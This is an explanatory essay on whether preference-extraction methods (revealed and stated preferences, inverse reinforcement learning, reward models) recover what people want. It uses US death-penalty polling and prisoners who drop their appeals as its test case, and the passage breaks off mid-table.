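# Can preference-extraction methods reveal what people want? Stated preferences, revealed preferences and the death penalty

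## What preference extraction is, and why the death penalty tests it

Preference extraction is any procedure that uses evidence about a person to infer how that person ranks outcomes. The evidence can include survey answers, purchases, votes, feelings of regret, or a guess at what the person would say after a month of reading. Economists use these procedures to judge whether a policy leaves people better off. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people want, also need them because nobody knows how to write down everything people want.

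The procedures don't always produce the same ranking, and when they differ it is hard to tell which ranking, if any, reflects what the person wants. Capital punishment in the United States is a good case for studying these differences. Pollsters have asked the public about it for decades, citizens and jurors vote on it, experimenters have informed people about it and asked them again, and some prisoners have chosen execution over further appeals.

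### Breakfast, and the vocabulary

A person prefers A to B when they rank A above B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. "He prefers cereal to curry" is comparative, unlike "cereal is good", and it is subjective because it attributes the ranking to a person, unlike "cereal is better than curry".

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong uses his own meals as an example in *Normative assumptions*. Most mornings he prefers cereal to curry, but at lunch he prefers curry. These preferences are consistent because he is ranking breakfasts and lunches. Asking which food he prefers without specifying the time of day leaves out something he cares about.

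A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Writing $A \succ B$ for "the person prefers A to B", the rule is

$$A \succ B \text{ if and only if } u(A) > u(B).$$

In Armstrong's breakfast example, a preference for cereal over curry can be represented by 2 for cereal and 1 for curry, or by 50 and −3, because only the order of the numbers matters. Representing someone's preferences this way requires a ranking that covers every pair of outcomes and has no cycles, and real people may not have one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that utility functions are at best approximate representations of human preferences.

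To extract the breakfast preference, one could ask Armstrong or watch him. Suppose the watcher is a machine that will do his shopping. Value learning means having an AI system learn what people want from evidence instead of giving it a fixed goal. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a version in which the system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. Imitation would be easier, but a machine that copied Armstrong could at best shop as well as he does. The ambitious machine has to get him more of what he cares about than he would have got himself, so it has to work out whether he ate the cereal because he likes it or because he had overslept.

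Preference extraction is only part of aligning AI to human values. *What are human values, and how do we align to them?* (2024) divides the work into eliciting values from people, reconciling them into a target, and training a model to pursue that target. Finding out what one person wants belongs to the eliciting stage. Combining the wants of millions of people is a separate problem, so a flaw in the voting rule used to combine them wouldn't be evidence that any one person's wants had been misread.

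Calling a preference an attitude is a substantive choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. On that definition, someone who takes the cereal prefers the cereal, whatever they were thinking, so an observer who sees the choice can hardly be wrong about the preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not gone that far, though some still hold that preferences only capture patterns of choice. The philosopher Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, rejects revealed preference theory outright. He also holds that preferences in economics are *total* evaluations, which take in everything the person thinks relevant. A voter may want a murderer to suffer, worry about executing an innocent person and resent the cost of the trial. Their preference,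 in this sense, is their overall judgment after weighing all of these considerations.

### Four families of method, and a town with two kinds of weather

Armstrong sorts the practical proposals into four families. One relies on behaviour and assumes that people are roughly rational, within their limits. This assumption lets us infer from Garry Kasparov's excellent play against the chess computer Deep Blue that he was trying to win, rather than trying to lose and playing well by accident. A preference inferred from what a person chooses among the options they had is called a revealed preference. Another family relies on what people say when asked, which gives stated preferences.

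Other methods use emotions such as regret, surprise and joy. When someone thinks "I shouldn't have done that", it is evidence that they wanted something else. If they add "and I knew it at the time", it is also evidence about their irrationality. The remaining methods use an explicit procedure to construct a person's values. They include coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to go by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They also include the simpler notion of an informed preference, which is what a person would prefer with full relevant information and clear thinking.

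The textbook AI Safety, Ethics, and Society, in *Preferences*, uses only stated, revealed and idealised preferences. Emotion arguably deserves a separate category, because regret usually comes after the outcome, when the person knows what they got.

According to Armstrong, such different procedures would return the same ranking because the things they measure roughly match in everyday situations. A person who regrets a purchase tends to avoid making it again and to tell friends that it was a mistake, so an observer could go by the regret, the behavior or the statement and reach much the same conclusion. He compares this to a town that has only bright sunny days and snowstorms. Barometric pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature are different things, but anyone there who knows one can predict the rest. If the town also had rainstorms and mild cloudy days, cloud would no longer go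 with cold, and a resident who had treated all four readings as measures of "bad weather" would have to decide what she meant by the term.

Armstrong expects a powerful AI to take people into conditions unlike any they have known, such as a world without absolute poverty, and he thinks they would want it to. Suppose that in such a world people's choices, statements and regrets each implied different preferences. He thinks it would be a mistake to ask which to follow, because once the methods stop agreeing, there is no assurance that any of them still tracks what people value. Choosing among them would require another method, which would in turn require a theory of what human values are.

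The methods also fail in ordinary life when applied naively. Some of the 1919 Chicago White Sox were trying to lose at baseball, witnesses in court are not always fully truthful, and people pay to be frightened at the cinema. Most of us know to discount such cases, but nobody has written down a general rule for identifying them, and people disagree about particular ones. Each correction therefore rests on another human judgement, which may also need correcting.

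One reply is that disagreement is useful, because several methods that fail in different ways may do better together than any one alone. The average of many rough guesses, for example, often beats a single careful one. Armstrong grants this, but asks what would count as a failure. Averaging helps when the guesses scatter around a common target, and he doubts that there is one.

### What "reliable" could mean

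People who call a preference-extraction method reliable may mean any of three things, and they often offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

The least demanding is *repeatability*, which means that the method gives the same answer twice when nothing that matters to the person has changed. Armstrong's switch to curry at noon doesn't count against repeatability, because the time of day matters to him. He argues in *Normative assumptions* that judging a shift irrational depends on a theory of which differences between situations are irrelevant.

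Some cases are fairly clear. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, describe four companies that changed the default for their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up for themselves, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after starting work. When the company signed them up and let them opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. Under either rule an employee could be in or out. Anyone who reads preferences off enrolment gets two answers to what looks like one question. (It may not be quite one question, since some employees perhaps took the default as advice.)

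Two methods show *agreement* when their results match, as when a person chooses what they say they prefer, or is later glad of what they chose. Agreement is better evidence than repeatability, but only to the extent that the methods can go wrong independently. Beshears and colleagues cite surveys in which workers, on average, rated their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified mutual fund. A worker who believes this might well put all her savings into the stock and also say that she prefers it, in which case her words and investments would agree because both rest on the same mistake.

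*Validity* is a stricter standard, which requires the answer to be what the person would stand by, or what is good for them. Beshears and colleagues use the second meaning when they write about normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. In their view, a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla reveals a normative preference, while a worker with all her savings in her employer's stock probably reveals some confusion about risk.

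The "stand by" reading is closer to what philosophers call ideally considered preferences. Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines these as the preferences I would have after thorough deliberation, with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. They seem hard to derive from a person's present preferences. Franklin, Ashton, Gorman and Armstrong argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) that this standard already contains meta-preferences, which are preferences about which of one's own preferences should count, or how they should be formed. People want their preferences to be formed calmly, with information and time to think. A man who wishes he didn't have racist instincts also has a meta-preference, and it affects any account of what he "really" wants.

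A deeper worry is that people contradict themselves, so there may be no true utility function against which to judge a method's validity. In the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?*, the essay's author suggests getting round this by imagining a ranking of every possible course of action, taking the best one, and counting any utility function that recommends it as true. A commenter replied that "best" raises the same problem, since whoever did the ranking would face difficult judgement calls with no independent standard to check them against. That objection looks sound for the hard cases, but it has less force for the worker with the employer's stock. If she learns that the stock is risky and moves her money, she has corrected a mistake by her own standards, whether or not she has a true utility function.

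### Why the death penalty

The death penalty involves both the public's preferences about policy and the condemned prisoner's preferences about their own life. Members of the public have views on whether the state should execute murderers at all, and jurors also have views on whether it should execute a particular one. Whose preferences are being measured affects what counts as a valid reading of them. People have preferences about other people, traditions and social justice as well as their own welfare, and a voter's view of capital punishment is mostly about those wider concerns. A reading of the voter's preferences is therefore valid if the voter would stand by it, and whether executions are good for the voter hardly matters. For the prisoner, both what they would stand by and what is good for them matter, and the two can conflict.

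The death penalty provides material for all four of Armstrong's families. Poll answers are stated preferences, while ballots, verdicts and abandoned appeals are choices. Prisoners who ask to die sometimes change their minds. In 1972, Justice Thurgood Marshall made a claim about informed preferences: that people fully informed about the death penalty would reject it unless they want retribution.

The death penalty is also remote from daily life, and Armstrong expects trouble with such subjects. Beshears and colleagues list limited personal experience among the conditions under which people's choices diverge from their interests, because people learn what suits them largely through feedback. Few voters have seen an execution, and a prisoner who chooses to be executed cannot learn from the outcome.

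The death penalty is therefore a severe test of preference-extraction methods, but an unrepresentative one. Methods that give conflicting results about executions may still work well for everyday choices, such as what to eat for breakfast. The test also can't show whether capital punishment is right, because a majority can want something unjust, and a prisoner's wish to die doesn't settle whether the state should kill him.

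### How a death sentence works in the United States

In 1972, a narrow majority of the Supreme Court struck down the country's existing death penalty in *Furman v. Georgia*. The present system dates from 1976, when *Gregg v. Georgia* brought the death penalty back with guidance for jurors and automatic appeals (The Marshall Project, 2026). The Legal Defense Fund's *Death Row U.S.A* (2025) lists 23 states and the District of Columbia as having no death penalty statute. The other 27 states, the federal government and the military have one, though some governors have suspended executions.

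A capital trial normally has two parts. Jurors first decide on guilt. If they convict, they hear further evidence in a penalty phase and usually decide the sentence too. Sometimes judges decide the sentence instead. Scott Mink, who pleaded guilty to murder in Ohio, asked a panel of three judges to sentence him to death. The usual alternative to a death sentence is life without parole, under which no parole board can release the prisoner, so a juror who votes against execution is not usually voting for eventual release.

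After a death sentence, a higher state court normally reviews the case whether or not the prisoner asks. Further challenges in state and federal courts can take many years, and the prisoner can also seek clemency, usually from the governor. So far, most death sentences have not ended in execution. The Marshall Project counted more than 9,000 death sentences since states restored the penalty, while the Death Penalty Information Center (2026) counted 1,664 executions up to May 2026, fewer than one for every five sentences. New death sentences have become rare, falling from a peak of 325 in 1986 to 23 in 2025.

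A prisoner who gives up the remaining appeals, and so brings the execution forward, is usually called a volunteer. Given the numbers above, a volunteer may be giving up a real chance of never being executed, as well as some years of waiting. Courts can require proof that the prisoner is mentally competent to decide; Michael Ross, whom Connecticut executed in 2005, had to persuade several judges that he was. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Execution Volunteers* (2024) counts at least 165 volunteers between 1976 and October 2024, about a tenth of all executions. The first was Gary Gilmore, whom Utah executed in January 1977, in the first execution of any kind after *Gregg*. The list includes only prisoners whose executions went ahead, so it leaves out anyone who asked to die but then changed their mind and went back to the courts for good.

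## How choices and answers are turned into a ranking

Suppose a prisoner gives up his appeals in March, resumes them in June and gives them up again in October. He has chosen dying sooner over fighting on, and also fighting on over dying sooner. An economist applying Samuelson's test would call him inconsistent. Someone else might say that he faced a different choice each time, or that he has a steady preference but doesn't always act on it. Each reading belongs to a different method, and each method yields a different ranking or none.

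### Choices that fit a utility function

Economists in the 1930s widely thought that nobody could measure utility, and *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) suggests that this was Samuelson's main reason for wanting to work from choices alone. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that if there is no motive to check choices against, consistency has to be a property of the choices themselves.

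Samuelson's test is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. A person who takes A when they could have had B fails the test if they take B on another occasion when they could have had A.

In an invented example, a prisoner has $10 a week to spend at the prison shop. In the first week coffee costs $1 a packet and stamped envelopes cost $2 each, and he buys two packets and four envelopes. In the second week the prices are swapped, and he buys four packets and two envelopes. He spends $10 each week, but he could have bought the other week's basket for $8. Each week he therefore passes over a basket he could afford and chooses in the other week, which violates the axiom.

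The weak axiom compares two baskets at a time, which isn't enough. With three or more goods, a shopper can satisfy it and still go round in a circle, buying A when B was affordable, B when C was affordable, and C when A was affordable. Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap in 1950 by ruling out circles of any length. The generalised axiom does the same but allows for ties. Write $x^t$ for the basket a person buys at prices $p^t$, and suppose that a chain of purchases leads from $x^1$ to $x^n$, with each basket in the chain affordable when the person bought the one before it. The axiom then requires

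$$p^n \cdot x^n \le p^n \cdot x^1.$$

When the person bought the last basket, the first one must not have been cheaper. If it was, they paid extra for a basket that ranked no higher than the first, based on their earlier purchases.

Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967 connects this test to utility. A finite list of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom if and only if there is a utility function, with more always better, that ranks each purchased basket at least as high as everything else affordable at the time. The proof also gives a recipe for building one. Look for a number $U_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$,

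$$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t \, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$

A computer can solve these inequalities quickly or show that they have no solution. When they have one, the function

$$u(x) = \min_t \left[ U_t + \lambda_t \, p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \right]$$

fits all the purchases. Economists use functions fitted to past choices to predict what people will choose from menus nobody has yet observed.

The condition that more is always better is needed because, without it, a utility function that gives every basket the same number would fit any list of purchases. A shopper who is indifferent between all baskets might buy any of them. Even with this condition, the test can be too easy to pass. If prices never change and a shopper spends all of a budget that grows each week, no violation is possible. When one utility function fits, many others usually do too, so it would be a mistake to assume that the one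 the computer returns is the shopper's own.

### Dropping the appeals twice

The weak axiom applies to any choice from a menu, even if the options have no prices. The prisoner chose "drop" over "continue" in March and "continue" over "drop" in June. Those two choices already violate the axiom, and his October choice makes it harder to say that he changed his mind only once.

The prisoner wasn't indifferent, since he signed motions and sat through hearings to get his way each time. The philosopher Johanna Thoma rules out indifference for a similar reason in a milder case in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021). She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, with both in the house on both days, but she would have made the same choices even if her flatmate had misplaced the drink she wanted.

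Thoma drank tea on the second day because she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm. Her choices are consistent if the options are described as "coffee on an ordinary day" and "tea before an important meeting". The prisoner's choices could be treated the same way, with "drop in March" and "drop in June" as different options.

The violation does disappear, but it would disappear whatever he had done. If every date makes a new option, no pair of options ever comes up twice, so no two choices can conflict. Even a man who decided by tossing a coin would pass the test. The dated ranking also doesn't help predict what he will do in November, whereas Thoma's flatmate can predict tea before her next meeting.

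As with Armstrong's breakfasts and lunches, somebody has to decide which differences between March and June matter. Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. One of his examples is a dinner guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. She is following the norm that it is rude to take the last apple, so her choices are consistent even though her preference seems to have reversed.

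"Drop while in solitary confinement" might be a good description of the prisoner's option if he was in solitary in March and October but not in June. Unlike a description based on dates, it can be tested by moving him out of solitary and seeing whether he resumes his appeals. But an observer who tries that description first is relying on an idea of what prisoners mind that didn't come from this prisoner's three choices.

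### Treating reversals as noise

Another approach is to expect reversals and count them. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a statistical model in which a person usually picks the option with the higher utility, and does so more reliably the bigger the gap:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}.$$

If the two utilities are equal, each option has an even chance. A gap of 1 gives the better option about a 73% chance. Run backwards, the formula turns frequencies into utilities, because the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds:

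$$u_A - u_B = \ln \frac{P}{1-P}.$$

Suppose a researcher asks 100 prisoners who have been sentenced to death which of two punishments they would rather have. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Comparison | Result | Odds | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life without parole over execution | 90 in 100 | 9 to 1 | ln 9 ≈ 2.2 |
| 20 years over life without parole | 99 in 100 | 99 to 1 | ln 99 ≈ 4.6 |
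| 20 years over execution (predicted) | 99.9 in 100 | 891 to 1 | ln 891 ≈ 6.8 |

If execution gets 0, life without parole gets 2.2 and 20 years gets 6.8. Nobody asked about 20 years against execution. The prediction comes from adding the two gaps, which amounts to multiplying the odds, and it assumes that each sentence carries the same number into every comparison. (The method also breaks down when everyone agrees. If all 100 had chosen 20 years over life without parole, no finite gap would be large enough.)

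It is tempting to read 2.2 as a measure of how much more these prisoners want to live. It isn't quite that. A fuller version of the formula has another number in it, usually written $\beta$, for how closely choices follow utility:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(u_A - u_B)}}.$$

Only the product of $\beta$ and the gap affects the frequencies. A gap of 2.2 with $\beta = 1$ gives 90 in 100, and so does a gap of 22 with $\beta = 0.1$. People who care ten times as much, but whose answers follow their wishes a tenth as closely, produce the same frequencies. The table sets $\beta$ to 1 by convention.

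Pooling the answers also hides whether individual prisoners waver or different prisoners want different things. Each of the 100 prisoners might have a 90% chance of choosing life on any given day, or 90 might always want life and 10 always want death. In both cases the researcher records about 90 answers for life, and the formula returns about 2.2.

The difference matters to anyone acting on the answers. If all 100 people waver, it would make sense to wait and ask again before doing anything irreversible. If 10 people always want death, waiting won't change their answer, and a utility of 2.2 in favour of life describes none of them. The researcher could find out by asking the same people twice. If each wavers independently, about 18 in 100 will switch, and if their preferences are fixed, nobody will. The untested comparison might also show which is true. If the 10 prefer death to any long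 imprisonment, 10 in 100 would choose execution over 20 years, while the model predicts about 1 in 900. But if the 10 object only to dying in prison, they would take the 20 years, and the prediction would seem accurate.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

So far each choice has been between two outcomes, but most behaviour is a series of actions whose results depend partly on luck. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each state or action, and the computer searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for it in 2000.

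The inputs are a list of the states a person can be in, the actions open to them, the probability that each action leads to each state, and a record of what the person did. The objective is to find rewards under which that behaviour was the best available. Write $\pi(s)$ for the action the person takes in state $s$, and $Q_R(s,a)$ for the total reward they can expect, under reward function $R$, if they take action $a$ now and then carry on as usual. The algorithm looks for an $R$ such that

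$$Q_R(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q_R(s, a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

The output is a reward function, which is supposed to say how good each state is for the person.

A toy example shows how many different rewards can satisfy this condition. A prisoner may appeal or withdraw. Execution has a reward of 0 whenever it happens, $W$ is the reward for the years of waiting during an appeal, and $L$ is the reward for the life sentence he gets if the appeal succeeds. If we assume, for illustration, that an appeal has a one-half chance of success, appealing is worth $W + L/2$ and withdrawing is worth 0. If he withdraws, every pair of numbers with $W + L/2 \le 0$ is consistent with his choice. He may value a life sentence ($L = 10$) but find the wait unbearable ($W = -10$), or he may hardly mind the wait ($W = -1$) but think life in prison is worse than death ($L = -10$). Setting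 both rewards to 0 also works, for the same reason that an indifferent shopper passes Afriat's test.

Ng and Russell knew that all-zero rewards fit any behaviour, so they added a rule for choosing among the candidates. The rule picks the rewards that maximise the observed action's lead over the next best action, minus a penalty for large rewards. The penalty tends to produce simple explanations. In the toy case, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1 and no penalty, the rule gives $W = -1$ and $L = -1$, meaning the prisoner hates both the wait and the life sentence. With a penalty of 0.75 per unit of reward, it gives $W = -1$ and $L = 0$, meaning he hates the wait but is indifferent between a life sentence and death. His behaviour is the same in both cases, and only the penalty chosen by the researcher differs.

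More behaviour would help, especially in varied circumstances. A prisoner who withdraws when the wait is ten years and appeals when it is one year has told an observer something about $W$. Real behaviour contains reversals, though, and the requirement that every action be the best available can't cope with them, so later researchers made the person noisily rational:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_R(s,a')}}.$$

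The algorithm then searches for the rewards that make the observed actions most probable. With two actions, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probabilities, now applied to courses of action. The earlier difficulty remains, since raising $\beta$ has the same effect on the probabilities as scaling up the rewards.

A rule like this is a planner, a model of how a person turns wants and beliefs into actions, including mistakes. The researcher supplies the planner, and in general it can't be inferred from the same behaviour that is used to infer the wants. The researcher also supplies the probabilities. In the toy example, the prisoner's chance of success was one half, but if he believed it was zero, his withdrawal is no evidence of how he would feel about a life sentence.

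### Reward models

Developers of AI systems such as chatbots mostly extract preferences by showing people two answers and asking which is better instead. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models with human feedback, Lambert calls inverse reinforcement learning conceptually close to this practice but oddly absent from it. Lambert justifies collecting comparisons on the grounds that people can reliably judge answers they could not have written themselves.

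The data come from annotators, often paid, who read a prompt and two responses and mark which response is better, sometimes on a graded scale. For early versions of its Claude models, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to favour one response. Other interfaces allow a tie. Developers then usually reduce each judgement to a pair, with one response labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

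Next comes the reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Developers train it on the pairs by adjusting it to reduce

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}},$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability that the annotator would choose as they did, so training pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the other's. Because the network learns patterns across many prompts, it can score responses that no annotator has seen. In the final step, the developers train the language model itself to produce responses that score well.

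A reward model trained on the 100 prisoners' answers would learn to score life without parole about 2.2 above execution, whether they all wavered or 10 of them always wanted to die, and would apply that score to everybody. With many options and many annotators, it is hard to say whose ranking the scores represent. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* considers direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Under idealised conditions, including fair sampling of pairs, this method favours a response according to how often it would beat the alternatives in head-to-head comparisons, which is essentially the voting rule called the Borda count. If developers ask about some kinds of response more often than others, or send certain pairs to a different group of annotators, they change the voting rule, probably without noticing.

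Lambert doubts that a single score is the right form for the answer. The classic justification for using one is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which shows that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, they can be represented as maximising the expected value of a utility function. Lambert thinks that essentially none of the conditions hold here, since people's preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed and can be circular when the material is complex. Some "preference data" doesn't come from anyone's preferences. For a prompt that asks for a reply in lower case, a developer can generate one response with the instruction and one without it, and have a program label the one that follows the instruction as chosen. This is a sensible way to train a model to follow instructions.

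### Asking people for a price

Economists also ask people what they want, because many of the things they need to value have no market. In a willingness-to-pay survey, the interviewer describes a change and asks whether the respondent would accept it at a certain cost, which varies between respondents. Suppose the change is replacing the death penalty with life without parole. If 70% say yes at $10 a year in extra tax, 50% at $40 and 20% at $100 (again, these are invented numbers), the median respondent values the change at about $40 a year.

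A choice experiment varies several things at once. Respondents might choose between two policies that differ in whether they allow executions, what share of murders is solved and how much tax people pay. From many such choices, the economist estimates how much each feature adds to a policy's utility, commonly with the same formula Bradley and Terry used. If replacing execution adds 0.6 and each extra dollar of tax subtracts 0.02, the replacement is worth 0.6/0.02, or $30.

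Putting the answer in dollars solves a problem that the prisoners' comparison left open. The noise factor $\beta$ multiplies both the 0.6 and the 0.02, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. This works because everything is measured in dollars, but a dollar matters less to the rich, so they can offer more for a change that they care about no more than other people do.

Many economists are bothered that respondents to these surveys never have to pay the amounts they agree to. A respondent who hates the death penalty can agree to any sum, either to influence the result or because agreeing feels decent. Others will say what they think makes them look good. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, imagines a man who talks about his love of classical music but whose Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift. People also say they would pay more for healthy food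 and then order the cheap burger.

The Spotify record is good evidence about what the man listens to. There is no such record for most of the comparisons in the prisoners' table, because no state offers condemned prisoners a choice between death, life in prison and 20 years. The public doesn't make that choice directly either, because the result of a vote depends on everyone else's ballots. An observer has to ask people about these preferences or infer them from some other choice.

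### Is choice enough?

The strongest case for revealed preference is that it doesn't depend on how people make their choices. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long thought, and psychologists have no single theory that covers all of these. Thoma argues that economists can leave these processes unspecified. If "she prefers A to B" means only that she does or would choose A over B, the same mathematics applies however she came to choose it. Researchers have also applied it to rats and pigeons.

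Thoma goes further and argues that the detailed rankings in economic models usually aren't in people's heads at all. To be consistent, her own ranking has to cover coffee on a day with no meeting, when she isn't running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. On an ordinary morning she thinks about none of this and drinks coffee because she likes the taste. Simple attitudes, such as liking coffee and wanting to stay calm, explain her behaviour, and the detailed ranking is a summary that helps an observer find them. The same could well be true of the prisoner, who hates solitary confinement and is afraid to die, but may never have ranked "dropping appeals while in solitary" against anything.

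Thoma's argument supports using revealed preference to describe and predict choices. It gives less support for using revealed preference to discover what people want, because on her account the ranking belongs to the observer's model, and the observer still has to infer people's wants from it.

Mistaken beliefs also make it hard to infer preferences from choices. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. Her choice doesn't show that she prefers wasabi. In *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), Thoma accepts that economists must describe options in a way that fits the chooser's beliefs, but argues that preference can still be nothing more than choice among options described that way. Beck reports Thoma's two rules for these descriptions. They must be consistent with what the person believes, and they must include any feature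 the person perceives that would change their choice.

Beck objects that a feature changes someone's choice only because they care about it, so an economist who follows the rule about features is using information about motives without calling it that. The prisoner's case supports his objection, at least where the record is short. Nobody can tell from only three choices whether solitary confinement belongs in the description unless they have some view of what motivates the prisoner.

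Critics also complain that "he chose it because he preferred it" explains nothing if preferring just means choosing. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) replies that an explanation can work by fitting many separate facts into one pattern. The economist Ian Little made a similar point in 1949, comparing a preference ranking to a map of England, which shows only the terrain but still helps people understand it.

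In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), Sen objects that people can choose something other than what they prefer without making a mistake. He uses the prisoners' dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately. Each will get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both will do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Suppose they stay silent because they live by a code against informing. An observer who infers their preferences from their silence will wrongly conclude that neither wants the shorter sentence he could have had by confessing. Sen also points out that the axioms seem reasonable only because we imagine a person with preferences behind the choices. Without such a person, it would be hard to say why choosing A today and B tomorrow is a fault.

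A defender can answer that the code is one of the things the suspects care about. If preferences are total evaluations, as Hausman holds, then each suspect prefers silence, all things considered. That answer works, but it means a preference may have little to do with the person's own good. A prisoner might drop his appeals to spare his victim's family more hearings, although he badly wants to live. His choice would correctly show how he ranks the two outcomes, but it would be poor evidence that execution is good for him.

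## Why behaviour does not separate wants from beliefs and mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from what they do, but a researcher must first supply a planner, which is a model of how the person's wants lead to actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that behaviour alone can't determine both the planner and the wants, and they argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

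They make the task as easy as they can. Their observer already knows the person's policy $\pi$, which covers what the person would do in every situation, so there is nothing more to learn by watching. The observer only has to split the policy into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ such that

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The reward function holds the person's wants. False beliefs, forgetfulness and biases all belong to the planner.

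Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns the reward function into $\pi$. The proof is to choose the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

### Explanations that always fit

Suppose a prisoner drops his appeal whenever he is in solitary confinement and continues it whenever he isn't. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct three explanations that fit this pattern of behaviour, or any other.

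| Explanation | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 for dropping in solitary or continuing outside it, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 for dropping in solitary or continuing outside it, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Drops in solitary and continues outside it, regardless of reward |

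All three explanations predict his actions perfectly, though nobody would believe any of them. The rational explanation implies that he cannot make a mistake, the anti-rational one that he fails at everything he attempts, and the indifferent one that he wants nothing.

Reversing the signs also works on sensible explanations. We can start with a good psychologist's best account of this prisoner, reverse everything he wants, and assume that he plans as if he wanted the opposite of these reversed wants. The two reversals cancel, so the new account predicts exactly the same actions as the psychologist's.

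Even an observer who knows what a prisoner would do in every circumstance can't separate his wants from his beliefs and mistakes, so seeing him choose in more varied circumstances doesn't help. It does reduce milder ambiguities, such as whether he hates the wait or the life sentence.

A machine also has no safe course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about the gap between how well a machine does for a person and how well it could have done. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function for which this gap is at least half the largest possible.

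### Why simplicity does not help

Many theories fit any set of data, so scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of a thing.

A program that describes a planner and a reward function can produce the policy with one short added instruction to run the planner on the reward function. So no explanation of a policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three absurd explanations are only slightly more complex than the policy, which makes them about as simple as an explanation can be. The rational one, for example, adds two instructions to the program for the policy: give a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy picks, and choose the action with the highest reward. Reversing a sensible explanation takes only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity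 can't be used to distinguish a person's wants from their opposites either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are considerably more complex than the absurd ones, though their argument is mostly qualitative. A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from participants' social security numbers changed what participants would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to specify what counts as a bias, and people's judgments about that differ between cultures and from one occasion to the next. So a sensible explanation contains information that isn't in the policy.

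The conjecture could be wrong, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by storing their wants and biases. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as the policy. The absurd explanations would still be only a few instructions longer than the policy, and the reversed one would be almost the same length as the sensible one. Simplicity would no longer count against the sensible explanation, but it would give little reason to prefer it.

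This argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is a single character. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the problem remains. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the three explanations in the table, but not others that divide the policy more evenly between the two.

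### One dropped appeal, four explanations

The absurd explanations are easy to dismiss in practice. Cases are harder when several believable explanations fit, and a prisoner's decision to drop his appeal has at least four. He may want to die. He may want to live but think the appeal is hopeless. He may want to escape the conditions he is held in. Or he may want to live but be choosing badly because he is depressed.

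The earlier toy model can represent all four. It assigns a reward of $W$ to the wait, $L$ to a life sentence and 0 to execution. If he believes his chance of success is $p$, appealing is worth $W + pL$ to him. The numbers are invented.

| Explanation | $W$ | $L$ | $p$ | Value of appealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants death | −1 | −10 | 0.5 | −6 |
| Thinks the appeal hopeless | −1 | 10 | 0 | −1 |
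| Wants to escape his conditions | −10 | 10 | 0.5 | −5 |
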